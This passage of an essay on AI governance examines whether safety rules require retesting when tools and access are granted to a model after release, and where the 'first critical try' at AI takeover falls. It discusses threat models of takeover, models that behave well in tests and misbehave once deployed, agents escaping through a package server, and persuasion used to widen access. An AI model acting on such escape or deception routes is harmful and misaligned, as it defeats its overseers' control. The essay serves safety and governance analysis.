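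A recent proposal has a similar gap. In late 2026, OpenAI suggested that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. It would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

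where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. Connecting the model to a terminal changes nothing in this formula. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations, so the proposal could still cover later grants if companies repeated those evaluations after adding tools.

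Even a change in the weights doesn't always lead to new precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not ordinarily require additional safety measures for a model that the company fine-tunes or distils from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.) The framework also covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase, but only once someone has noticed the increase.

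Anthropic now relies on periodic reports. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July provides for Risk Reports with external review. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic publishes these regularly and must also explain how the risk analysis changes if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers harm from use by customers and within the company.

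A periodic report suits small, scattered changes better than a compute rule does, because its writers can look at everything people have connected to a model since the last report. But a report doesn't necessarily include new tests, so its writers could note that customers now run the model overnight and still rely on measurements taken before that began.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, contains a six-monthly check. Twice a year, OpenAI decides whether to update the risk report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if any of three conditions holds:

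- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The first exception depends on what OpenAI means by "capabilities". If the word means absolute capabilities, a model with the same weights will usually qualify, whatever tools people have added. If it means what the model can do with current tools, OpenAI may need a new test to find out whether the exception applies. The second exception makes sense for a model that customers are about to abandon, but some may keep using it and give it more access.

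### Rules about access

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest company rule on later grants. The rule covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the existing reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. The examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. The framework separately covers agents that substantially extend the capability frontier, including important ones that only OpenAI's staff use.

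When a deployment falls under the framework, OpenAI runs its automated evaluations and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group also decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework.

Before any new test, OpenAI has to judge that the change is significant, that the old reports no longer apply, and that the new deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This avoids testing every minor change to ChatGPT, but it also means that OpenAI has to estimate what a new tool will add before measuring it. Published comparisons of scaffolds suggest that such estimates can be badly wrong.

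In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to combine its safeguards across training and deployment. Its September assessment of Astra still relied on the April 2025 version. Since then, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. At each stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The rule therefore covers changes in affordances, since a model can move from a sealed research environment to an employee's laptop with the same weights. Release to customers is the last stage, so no later change of stage can trigger another review.

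The *Frontier Governance Framework* goes a little further for models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. Its examples include further training, a serious incident, and the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" if these materially increase risk. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it has reason to think a model's risks have changed, but it doesn't promise to.

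Building a model into OpenAI's own coding agent is plainly an integration, because that agent is one of "OpenAI's systems". If a customer builds the model into its own agent, only the word "use" could cover the change, and OpenAI would have to know about it.

The duties behind this framework come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53, enacted in 2025. The code treats affordances both as a source of risk and as a reason to reassess a model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. They could include the addition of a major new tool, but "substantially modified" more naturally suggests a change to the model itself.

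Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. These criteria help to decide which models fall under the stricter rules, but they don't require a new test whenever somebody connects a tool.

Another EU rule covers people who modify somebody else's model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that they take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This rule also depends on training compute, so a firm could give a model unrestricted access to its servers without triggering it.

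The law may share these gaps with company policy because it grew out of company policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Developers wrote those frameworks to govern their own decisions.

Some provisions cover only what happens after a test. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's commitment that, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's governance bodies will review and approve a response plan. This could lead to strong precautions, but only if someone has tested the model and found that it reached the threshold.

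### An agent that works overnight

Suppose a firm has used a model in a chat window for a year. It now connects the same model to a terminal, gives it access to the firm's server credentials, and lets it work overnight without approval. The table shows what would happen under each rule if it covered the model.

| Rule | What leads to a new assessment | Type of trigger | Does the firm's agent qualify? |
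|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | A significant change in deployment conditions that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Affordances | Probably only if OpenAI makes the change |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers | Affordances | No, customers already have the model |
| OpenAI's report updates | Grounds to think the risks are no longer acceptable | Weights, affordances or an incident | Possibly, if OpenAI learns of it and thinks it matters |
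| OpenAI's six-monthly check | Six months, with exceptions | Time | Probably not, if "capabilities" means those of the weights |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | A fourfold increase in compute, or three months | Compute or time | Only through the three-month test |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A regular report, or a significantly more capable new model | Time or weights | At most as part of the next regular report |
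| Google DeepMind's response plans | An alert threshold reached | Test result | Not without a test |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | A modification using over a third of the original compute | Compute | No, it uses none |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Mainly weights | Probably not |

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to test the combination the firm has created. The firm may have other obligations, for example under a contract or data protection law, and the EU has further rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. A careful firm would test the agent anyway to protect itself.

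The developer may already have done some of this testing. OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available, and if the model had a terminal in those tests, the firm's terminal may not make it much better at hacking than the tests showed. But the developer can't have tested the model with this firm's credentials, and may know little about how it behaves when it runs all night on the firm's servers.

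The answer could be different if OpenAI itself launched an overnight mode with stored credentials for all its customers. The company would then be changing the deployment conditions, and the clause in the *Preparedness Framework* could well apply. If the firm's agent caused a serious incident, OpenAI might have to update its report, but only after the harm had occurred.

Small changes can also add up without any one of them triggering a rule that requires retesting. One firm running a model as an agent overnight hardly changes how the model is used worldwide, but if ten thousand firms start doing so over a year, its use changes materially, even though the developer would not have noticed any single firm's change.

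Companies that sell agents built on other companies' models could fill some of this gap. But the 2025 AI Agent Index, which documented 30 prominent agents, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. The index measures disclosure better than testing, since some developers may test their agents and keep the results private, but a firm choosing an agent can't rely on results it can't see.

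ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside firms, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". That is a sensible place to begin after the Hugging Face attack, but it leaves for later the tools and access that customers grant.

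### Auditing every change

Sharkey and colleagues propose a much broader rule. They want an audit of every proposed change to a system's affordances, including its plug-ins, scaffold, guardrails and number of users. Audits would consist of risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations, and either the developer's staff or outsiders could carry them out. Before deployment, auditors would examine how people will use the system. If the audit found a danger, an enforceable plan would specify what happens next, such as stopping the deployment.

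They would also require a new audit when a developer changes a retrieval database, and perhaps when it changes a system prompt. If the database grows while the system runs, they think auditing would have to be constant. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and these notes work much like a growing database. Taken literally, the proposal could require constant auditing of the overnight agent even if the firm never added another tool.

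One objection to retesting after every change is that there are far too many changes to audit. Suppose 10,000 firms each alter an agent once a month, which makes 120,000 changes a year. If an audit takes a team two weeks, each team can do about 25 a year, and the firms would need 4,800 teams. Auditors with the right skills are already scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, lists expanding the supply of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges.

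Many different people can also make these changes. An audit of "proposed" changes depends on somebody reporting them first, but an employee who connects a new tool may not tell anyone. Sharkey and colleagues recognise that users can supply new scaffolds. They hope that evaluations beforehand will help to predict the dangers, but it is difficult to test for tools that don't exist yet.

Sharkey and colleagues deliberately put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility, though they believe all their proposals could be carried out. They also argue that auditing should increase with both a system's absolute capabilities and its affordances, which offers one way to reduce the burden. A weak model that gains access to a calendar might need only a checklist, while a highly capable one that gains administrator credentials would need a full audit. If one change in a thousand needed a full audit,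 the 120,000 changes would require 120 audits, which five teams could do.

OpenAI already applies a version of this principle to monitoring. In August, it required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. Once it judged that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Monitoring every model with any tool would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with the most dangerous combinations of models and tools.

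Tiers work only if each grant is sorted into the right one. Grants that look minor one at a time can be dangerous together, so the reviewer should compare the proposed set-up with the last one tested and consider all the additions together.

Grouping changes into stages can also reduce the number of audits. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before each expansion in who can use a system, starting with trusted researchers. A firm could expand an agent's access in a similar way, letting it first read files, then change copies of them, then change live systems under supervision, and finally work unattended. New tools within a stage would need only a light check, and the firm would run a fuller test before the next stage. The stages would still need careful definitions, since permission to "read files" could include files that contain passwords.

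### Reopening the safety case

Tiers and stages determine how closely to look at a change, and a safety case can help determine what to look for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other hazardous industries have long used them. Because the argument is about a given context, a change of context can invalidate it even if the system is otherwise the same.

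Take the firm's model when it was still in a chat window. A simple safety case might rest on three claims.

1. The model can't run commands, so it can't damage the servers directly.
2. It has no credentials, so a stranger who tricks it can't use it to get into company accounts.
3. An employee reads every suggestion before acting on it, so most serious mistakes go no further.

The terminal makes the first claim false, the credentials the second, and permission to work overnight the third. A clean test in the chat window would still accurately record what happened there, but the argument that relied on it would no longer hold. To restore the argument, the firm would need new claims, such as that the credentials open only a test server and that an automated monitor stops destructive commands. It could then test those claims instead of repeating every earlier test.

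OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes arguments of the same type. Its possible grounds for safety include restricted permissions that leave a model without the channels it would need to cause harm, and effective oversight of the model's actions by people and AI. Anyone who widens the permissions or removes the oversight should therefore expect to revisit the safety argument, even if the model's capability scores haven't changed.

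Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions and conditions under which they hold, and lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. They warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They therefore propose combining occasional thorough reviews of slow-changing matters, such as company governance, with reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring of anything that changes quickly.

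A firm could implement a basic version fairly easily. It could list the tools, accounts and approval settings with which it last tested its agent, and have software refuse to start the agent if the current settings go beyond that list. An employee who wanted to add a new tool would have to ask for a review. The firm would also have a record of how far the agent had moved from its tested set-up.

When OpenAI justifies accepting a model's risks, it already documents reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. If developers published these conditions in a form that customers could check, developers and customers could divide the testing. The developer has specialist testers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so it would give the model strong tools and measure its dangerous abilities. The customer would test only what it had added,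 since it knows what its credentials unlock.

Existing proposals do not give the firm that job. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough, but excludes companies that build products on those systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, addresses changes to a model's weights. It says that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

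Smaller firms may also lack the skill to write a safety case or the money to have one checked. They could reuse a standard case for a common set-up, such as a coding agent confined to a test server, and pay for expert help only if their own set-up went beyond it. Standard cases would probably cover a large share of ordinary agents, though insurers or regulators might have to give firms a reason to use them.

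None of these arrangements would stop people who intend to do harm. The group behind GTG-1002 would not have asked for a review before connecting Claude to its attack framework. Against such users, a developer has to rely on testing before release and detecting misuse afterwards.

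## Where does the first critical try fall if access can be granted later?

A firm that skips a retest can usually repair the damage and test more carefully next time, but a failure on the first critical try would be so complete that there is no next time. A developer could concentrate its effort on the test before release if that try always came at release. But if it can come with a later grant, someone also has to be careful wherever people add tools and access.

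### What the phrase means

In his *List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". (Alignment means giving an AI the aims its makers intend.) He meant the first attempt to operate an AI at a level of intelligence where, if it were unaligned, it would kill everyone on Earth. The passage, which Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) quotes, gives five examples of an AI at that level:

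- It can build a "nanosystem" (machinery on a molecular scale) and has explicit authorisation to do so.
- It can build one, and can also get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together.
- It can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks.
- It can manipulate people as if they were machinery, and has any two-way channel to them.
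- It can improve itself until it can hire or manipulate people in these ways.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he argues that once they run a system at the dangerous level, they can no longer learn from a bad enough mistake.

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) because he thought people kept misreading it as a claim that experiments are useless. One of his examples is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929. The French had experience from the First World War and had thought about the gaps. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forest of the Ardennes, enough time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that,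 and France fell before it could use what it had learned. Yudkowsky argues that a plan for surviving superintelligence similarly has to rest on experiments that wouldn't kill everyone if they failed, and then work in conditions those experiments couldn't reproduce.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same division in *If Anyone Builds It*, where they call the two periods Before and After. After begins when the AI sees a realistic option of killing everyone. Researchers can test as much as they like Before, but the alignment they achieve has to carry over to After. In all these texts, safe tests come before the critical try. A test could be the critical try only if the tested system were already dangerous enough, and then the test wouldn't be safe.

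Carlsmith gives the most precise version. He ties the first critical try to the first point at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. For a single AI, the reasoning has two steps. At some point people will build an AI that would succeed if it chose to take over the world. At that point, they need it not to choose to. Until then, people can be safe because the AI isn't able to take over. Afterwards, they depend on how it makes choices. (He also considers advantages that several AIs hold together, which raise further problems.)

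This does not yet show how likely failure is. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, and that an AI might be safe by default even if nobody could be sure beforehand. He also doubts that the first step is inevitable. He wants people to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI is ever in a position to take it over.

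### Placing the critical try at release

Someone who thinks of release as the dangerous moment might argue as follows.

1. Some AI will be able to cause an irreversible catastrophe if it tries.
2. Whether it can do so depends on the trained model alone.
3. The test before release is the last check on that model.
4. So the decision to release the model, resting on that test, is the first critical try.

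Nobody seems to have defended all four steps in writing, so this argument is a reconstruction, but parts of it are common. People routinely speak of dangerous models, as if the danger were a property of the weights. The third step also resembles how companies and governments have approached the problem. METR observes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many developers' safety policies, and past work by outside testers including METR itself, focus on testing before deployment. It compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the product mainly endangers the person who buys it. CFG, a European think tank, describes the first wave of AI policy in similar terms in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Neither organisation endorses the argument, and METR thinks this focus is inadequate because a model can be dangerous before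 it is deployed.

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* comes closest to putting the break at release. An evaluation has to be safe, so testers must limit what the AI can do. A useful deployment has to give the AI at least some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. A clever enough model could use that difference to tell testing from deployment, behave well in every test, and misbehave only once deployed.

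But the piece defines "safe" and "dangerous" by the environment, especially how much autonomy the AI has there. A deployment that gave a model very little autonomy could therefore be on the safe side, and cross to the dangerous side only later, when someone gave the model more. The piece mostly treats the distinction as binary, though it notes that there are degrees in practice. It also raises the concern that an AI might use gradual changes during a deployment as evidence that it has been in real use for a while.

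### Why later grants break the argument

Later grants contradict the second step. Let $K$ be the level of effective capability at which a system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. It is possible that

$$C(m, A_{\text{release}}) < K \leq C(m, A_{\text{later}})$$

with the same model $m$ on both sides. On the day of release, this model couldn't cause the catastrophe however hard it tried. If its developer had misjudged its aims, people could still find out and correct the mistake. They lose that chance only when someone gives it the later access, so the release decision isn't the critical try.

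The first step of the argument still holds. There may still be an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the possibility of later grants is no reason to think it will be easier to align. If anything, later grants let more people bring about the critical try.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith don't need the second step, and their writing fits badly with it. In Yudkowsky's first example, the AI counts as dangerous partly because somebody has authorised it to build the nanosystem. The same network wouldn't count as dangerous if it lacked both the authorisation and the skill to act without it. The distinction between Before and After also depends on the options the AI has.

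Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. It describes the central problem as getting safe behaviour on these inputs when people can safely test only on others. People can sometimes be confident about behaviour they haven't tested. Carlsmith, for example, is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. He adds that an AI doesn't have to be safe on every imaginable dangerous input, only on those it will in fact meet, a point he repeats in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. People who give an AI more access help determine which dangerous inputs it will meet.

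Carlsmith's earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also warns that even if a system genuinely behaved well in testing, deployment may bring new inputs, opportunities and capabilities that the testers would have struggled to anticipate.

The reconstructed argument also has an internal problem. If the second step were true, and the weights alone settled whether a model could cause the catastrophe, the model could already cause it during the test, when its weights are the same. The critical try would then be the first time anyone ran the model, and the release decision would come too late. Release can matter only if it changes what the model can do, and it does that by changing the model's access, which would be irrelevant if the second step were true.

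When a developer serves a model through its own interface, customers keep adding tools and permissions for as long as they use it. A defender could replace the second step with the weaker claim that a model's access jumps at release and hardly grows afterwards, but that claim describes these models poorly.

Release is a better candidate for the first critical try when the developer publishes the model's weights. Such a model may be unable to do great harm until somebody writes a better scaffold for it, perhaps years later. But nobody can stop people from connecting it to that scaffold, so publication may be the last decision about the model that anyone could have made differently. If so, the release decision is critical even though the danger arrives later.

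Carlsmith also uses "critical try" in a broader sense. Any action that relies on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if a false assumption would lead to a failure one regards as critical. For example, taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the water not being poisoned. This is usually nothing to worry about, because the assumption is almost certainly true. He expects many arguments for the safety of AI systems, especially in the near term, to rest on claims that the AI is unable to do something, and he regards relying on such a claim as its own kind of critical try.

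In this broader sense, a release based on a capability test can be a critical try, but the assumption it relies on depends on the kind of release. A developer that publishes the weights assumes that $C(m, A) < K$ for every $A$ that anyone will ever build, while a developer that offers the model in a chat window assumes only that the inequality holds for the access the chat window provides, plus whatever the model could obtain from there. A customer who later connects the model to their own servers relies on a new assumption, which may be much less certain than the developer's.

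### One model, several possible moments

If access matters, the timing of the critical try depends on the model's tools and access as well as the model itself, so the same model may reach it at quite different times if people use it differently.

The first critical try may come long after release, on a day that nobody thinks important. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when one is happening. The loss of a space probe, described in *Irretrievability*, shows how ordinary such a day can look. NASA launched the Viking 1 lander in August 1975, and it worked on the surface of Mars for six years. In November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to look after its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers couldn't undo the mistake and never regained contact.

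Yudkowsky uses the story to show that a means of correcting errors can itself fail. It also shows that the irreversible step can be a piece of routine maintenance seven years after launch. (The comparison isn't exact, since the update changed the lander's software and didn't give it new access.)

In a comment on the same essay, a reader suggests calling a try critical if it will probably rule out another. For access, this suggests asking whether the system could use a grant to stop people from taking it back. Permission to read a folder of invoices would rarely allow this. Control of the account that manages everyone else's permissions might, if the system were capable enough, although an administrator could grant either one just as quickly.

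The person who makes the critical grant may never have tested the model. The customer and the developer could each believe the other had checked.

There may not even be one person who makes the first critical try. Carlsmith counts copies of the same weights as a single agent if they share a common history and work towards the same outcomes in the world. Suppose ten thousand firms each let copies of one model run a small part of their business. No firm has given the model nearly enough access to take over, but if the copies share the same aims and can act together, they have all the access that the ten thousand firms granted. The six-thousandth grant might be the one that takes them past $K$, and the firm that makes it would see nothing unusual. This would not apply to copies that each cared only about their own fate, because Carlsmith wouldn't count them as one agent. It is unclear how far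 the copies of any present model share aims in this sense.

The critical try can also come before release, if a test or a training run gives the model real access. Carlsmith's 2022 report says that, other things equal, it is better for a failure to come before deployment, because people usually control a system more tightly then. The hacking tests of 2026 often lacked that tighter control, because agents ran without the usual filters and some reached the live internet. The agents did nothing irreversible on the scale at issue here, but a far more capable model with the same accidental access could have had its critical try during a benchmark.

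Some models never reach a release decision. For example, OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If a company keeps its most capable model for its own researchers, it never makes the release decision that the fourth step of the reconstruction refers to.

### Capability and access on one plane

One can picture the boundary on a plane, with absolute capability going up and affordances going across. Let $k$ be a model's absolute capability, treated as fixed by its weights, and let $a$ measure its affordances. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system could cause an irreversible catastrophe whenever

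$$k \times a \geq 30.$$

The boundary is then the curve $k = 30/a$, which falls as $a$ increases. Each cell in the table gives $k \times a$, and bold cells are on or over the boundary.

| Absolute capability | Text to a few researchers ($a = 1$) | Tools and the internet ($a = 3$) | Money and many copies ($a = 6$) | Control of vital infrastructure ($a = 10$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 30$ | **30** | **90** | **180** | **300** |
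| $k = 10$ | 10 | **30** | **60** | **100** |
| $k = 6$ | 6 | 18 | **36** | **60** |
| $k = 2$ | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |

Suppose a model has a capability of 6. Its developer tests it with tools and internet access, which raise its capability to 18, and correctly concludes that it couldn't cause the catastrophe. The developer releases it with the same access. A year later, a customer gives it a large budget and lets it run unlimited copies of itself, which raises its capability to 36. The customer has now made the critical try, even though the test was accurate and nobody has retrained the model.

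A model with a capability of 2 reaches only 20, even with control of vital infrastructure. It would need affordances of 15 to reach the threshold, which is off the scale, so no grant in the table gives it a critical try. It could still do a lot of ordinary damage, for instance by running a power grid badly, but people would still be alive to take the grid back.

The third point is a model with a capability of 30. It reaches the boundary even when it can only send text to a few researchers. It could therefore cause the catastrophe the first time anyone ran it, whether or not it was granted more access later.

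All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true shape of the boundary. Affordances don't lie on one scale, since two grants that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Capability doesn't either, because a model may be much better at hacking than at persuasion. The true boundary should still never slope upwards, because an extra tool can't lower effective capability.

The picture also shows two kinds of change that discussions of superintelligence tend to treat as one. Further training usually moves a model up, and a later grant moves it to the right. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly mean the upward movement, as when they worry about how an AI's mind may change on the way to superintelligence. A model that moves only to the right is at least the same model that people tested, so they have to predict its behavior in new circumstances but not the behavior of a different mind.

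The boundary can also move. Carlsmith's proposal to keep the world strong relative to any one AI amounts to raising the boundary above 30. A war or a natural disaster could lower it. If it fell to 18, the model with a capability of 6 would be over the boundary without any retraining or any access beyond what it had at release.

Being over the boundary means that the system would cause a catastrophe if it tried to. Reaching the boundary is a critical try and not yet a failure, because the system may not attempt to cause one.

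### When a narrow channel is enough

The best reply to this argument is that access hardly matters for the models people should worry about most. Yudkowsky's fourth example, the AI that can manipulate people like machinery, needs only a two-way channel to a person. If researchers can read what it writes and answer, it could talk them into providing whatever else it needed. The first critical try would then come when somebody first switched it on, regardless of what access was granted later.

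Carlsmith gives some support to this, noting that as AIs become more capable, people can safely test them in fewer situations. In the limit, no safe test would be left. A superintelligence that was good enough at manipulation might be dangerous for people to have any moderately rich exchange with, and one that was good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most available computer security.

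A channel can be enough if it leads to a wider one, as when a system at a terminal persuades its testers to connect it to the internet. In the numerical example, suppose this persuasion takes a capability of 12. A model with that capability reaches only $12 \times 1 = 12$ at the terminal, but $12 \times 3 = 36$ online, which is over the boundary of 30. So a model that can widen its own access is critical from its first run at a capability of 12, instead of the 30 it would need using the terminal alone. The boundary that matters for safety is therefore the one for reachable capability, which is lower than the table suggests.

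For the reply to hold, several things would have to be true.

The channel would have to carry enough information. A system that gives researchers one yes-or-no answer a day conveys at most 365 bits a year, about as much as 46 characters of plain text. This leaves very little room for persuasion, though a wrong "yes" about something important could still do harm. A coding assistant whose programs people run without reading them can convey far more, even if its output is also only text.

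An AI could cause a catastrophe through that channel only if there were a way to do it that took no more skill than an AI could reach. Being extremely persuasive wouldn't help it much if the people at the terminal had no authority to connect it to anything and no way of getting that authority. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system would find a way. Nobody has shown how capable it would have to be, or that a way exists for every channel a careful developer might use.

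The system would also have to get through before anyone noticed and stopped it. If it failed, the researchers would learn something they could use for the next model. Carlsmith says that safe tests become scarcer only if people's control over what AIs can do fails to keep up. If developers improved their isolation as fast as models got better at getting round it, they might be able to keep a narrow channel narrow.

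The incidents of 2026 partly support the reply, because OpenAI's package server was a much wider channel than the company had thought. But the agents got out through particular flaws in that server, which OpenAI could fix or remove, and people eventually took the access back. The incidents therefore fall far short of showing that *any* channel would be enough for a more capable model.

Even if the reply is right, it doesn't support the claim about release. The critical try for a model that needs only a narrow channel is its first run, which may well happen during training, since some developers now train models with tools. That run comes before anyone decides about release. On this view the test before release is itself dangerous, and passing it may show only that the model didn't use the opportunity.

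It also matters which kind of model arrives first. Suppose capability in the example rises steadily from 6 to 30. It passes 10, where a model with ordinary tools and the internet is already over the boundary, and customers today routinely give models that much access. Unless people restrict access increasingly as models improve, the first AI able to cause the catastrophe would be a moderately capable one with wide access. The model that needs only a terminal would come first if capability jumped past the middle of the table, or if developers kept every model in that range off the internet. So someone who finds the narrow-channel reply convincing about superintelligence could still expect the first critical try to depend on access.

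### Does "first" pick out one moment?

There may be no single first crossing of the boundary, which has been treated so far as a sharp line. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that, because an attempted takeover would succeed with some probability, there may be no particular point at which an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. There may instead be a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last.

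The same could be true of a series of grants to one model. Suppose a takeover attempt would succeed with probability 1% after the first grant, 5% after the second, 20% after the third and 60% after the fourth. If "critical" means more likely than not to succeed, the fourth grant is the first critical try. But if the model had made a separate attempt after each of the earlier three, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be

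$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \approx 0.25,$$

assuming the attempts were independent and people allowed it to go on after each failure. A cutoff of 50% would be a strange reason to relax about the first three.

Yudkowsky probably wouldn't accept that the first critical try has to be a moment. In *Irretrievability*, he says that having only one shot is a property of a whole project over time. A new shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it gets one attempt at the business. France's many battles and plans were all part of a single attempt to survive the war. On this reading, every test, release and later grant is part of one attempt to develop superintelligence without dying, so moving the danger from release to a later grant doesn't weaken his argument. However, "first critical try" then doesn't help a developer decide which of those steps to check most carefully.

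Comments on the essay give other answers. One lists different events that people could reasonably call the first critical try, including the whole process of handing safety work over to AIs and the eventual superintelligence that those AIs build. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, prefers to say that there will be multiple critical tries. He thinks there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that what people do beforehand with weaker AIs can substantially change that probability.

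Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, treats "first" as a matter of degree. An attempt is more of a first try the more it differs from everything before it in ways that matter. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is almost entirely a first try, while launching an eleventh capsule identical to ten that came back safely is hardly one, even if the astronauts are new. He calls an attempt critical if its failure would be unacceptable.

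By this standard, granting access later is often less of a first try than deploying a new model, because the weights haven't changed and people may have months of experience with them. It is closer to a first try when the grant gives the model an option unlike any it had before. Connecting an office assistant to a second calendar is like the eleventh capsule, but giving it unsupervised control of the company's money may be closer to the first launch, even if it has handled calendars well.

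Kokotajlo expects several such tries as each generation of AI helps to build the next, and he points out that the risks add up. With two independent tries that each have a one-in-three chance of failure, at least one fails with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%.$$

The risks from two grants to the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the model's aims alone decide whether it misbehaves, and both grants offer an equally good opportunity, a model that behaves well after the first will also behave well after the second, so the total risk stays at one in three. If the second grant creates situations that the first didn't, the total could be closer to 56%, the figure for two independent risks.

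Another commenter doubts that "first" means anything useful, and asks what would count as a first try at deflecting a large asteroid if deflecting a small one doesn't. By that standard, the commenter argues, one might as well say that humanity's first try at surviving AI came in 2019, with GPT-2. Defining a critical try in terms of a decisive advantage answers this fairly well. GPT-2 couldn't have taken over the world with any tools that existed at the time, so running it wasn't a critical try, and "first" refers only to the first critical try.

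A related objection is that "last try" would be a better name. The AI that disempowered humanity would come after many other general AIs, and people would have learned from all of them. It would be the last try because people would not get another.

The first critical try is the last only if it fails. If the AI behaves well, people will build more capable ones and give them more access, and Carlsmith counts each further leap to new dangerous inputs as another try that must succeed the first time. He adds that getting the first leap right would be meaningful evidence about the approach, and that people could use the AI they had made safe to help with the next one.

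The objection is still right that "first" makes people sound less experienced than they may be. A firm could have worked with a model for a year before giving it a critical grant, and would know a good deal about how it behaves. But all of that experience would come from a time when the model couldn't have taken over even if it had tried.

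## Does granting access in stages give more chances to correct mistakes?

A firm could plan its first year with a model to learn as much as possible. It could widen the model's access in small stages and withdraw that access if something went wrong. If danger depends partly on access, many failures would then happen while people could still correct them.

### Learning from failures that people survive

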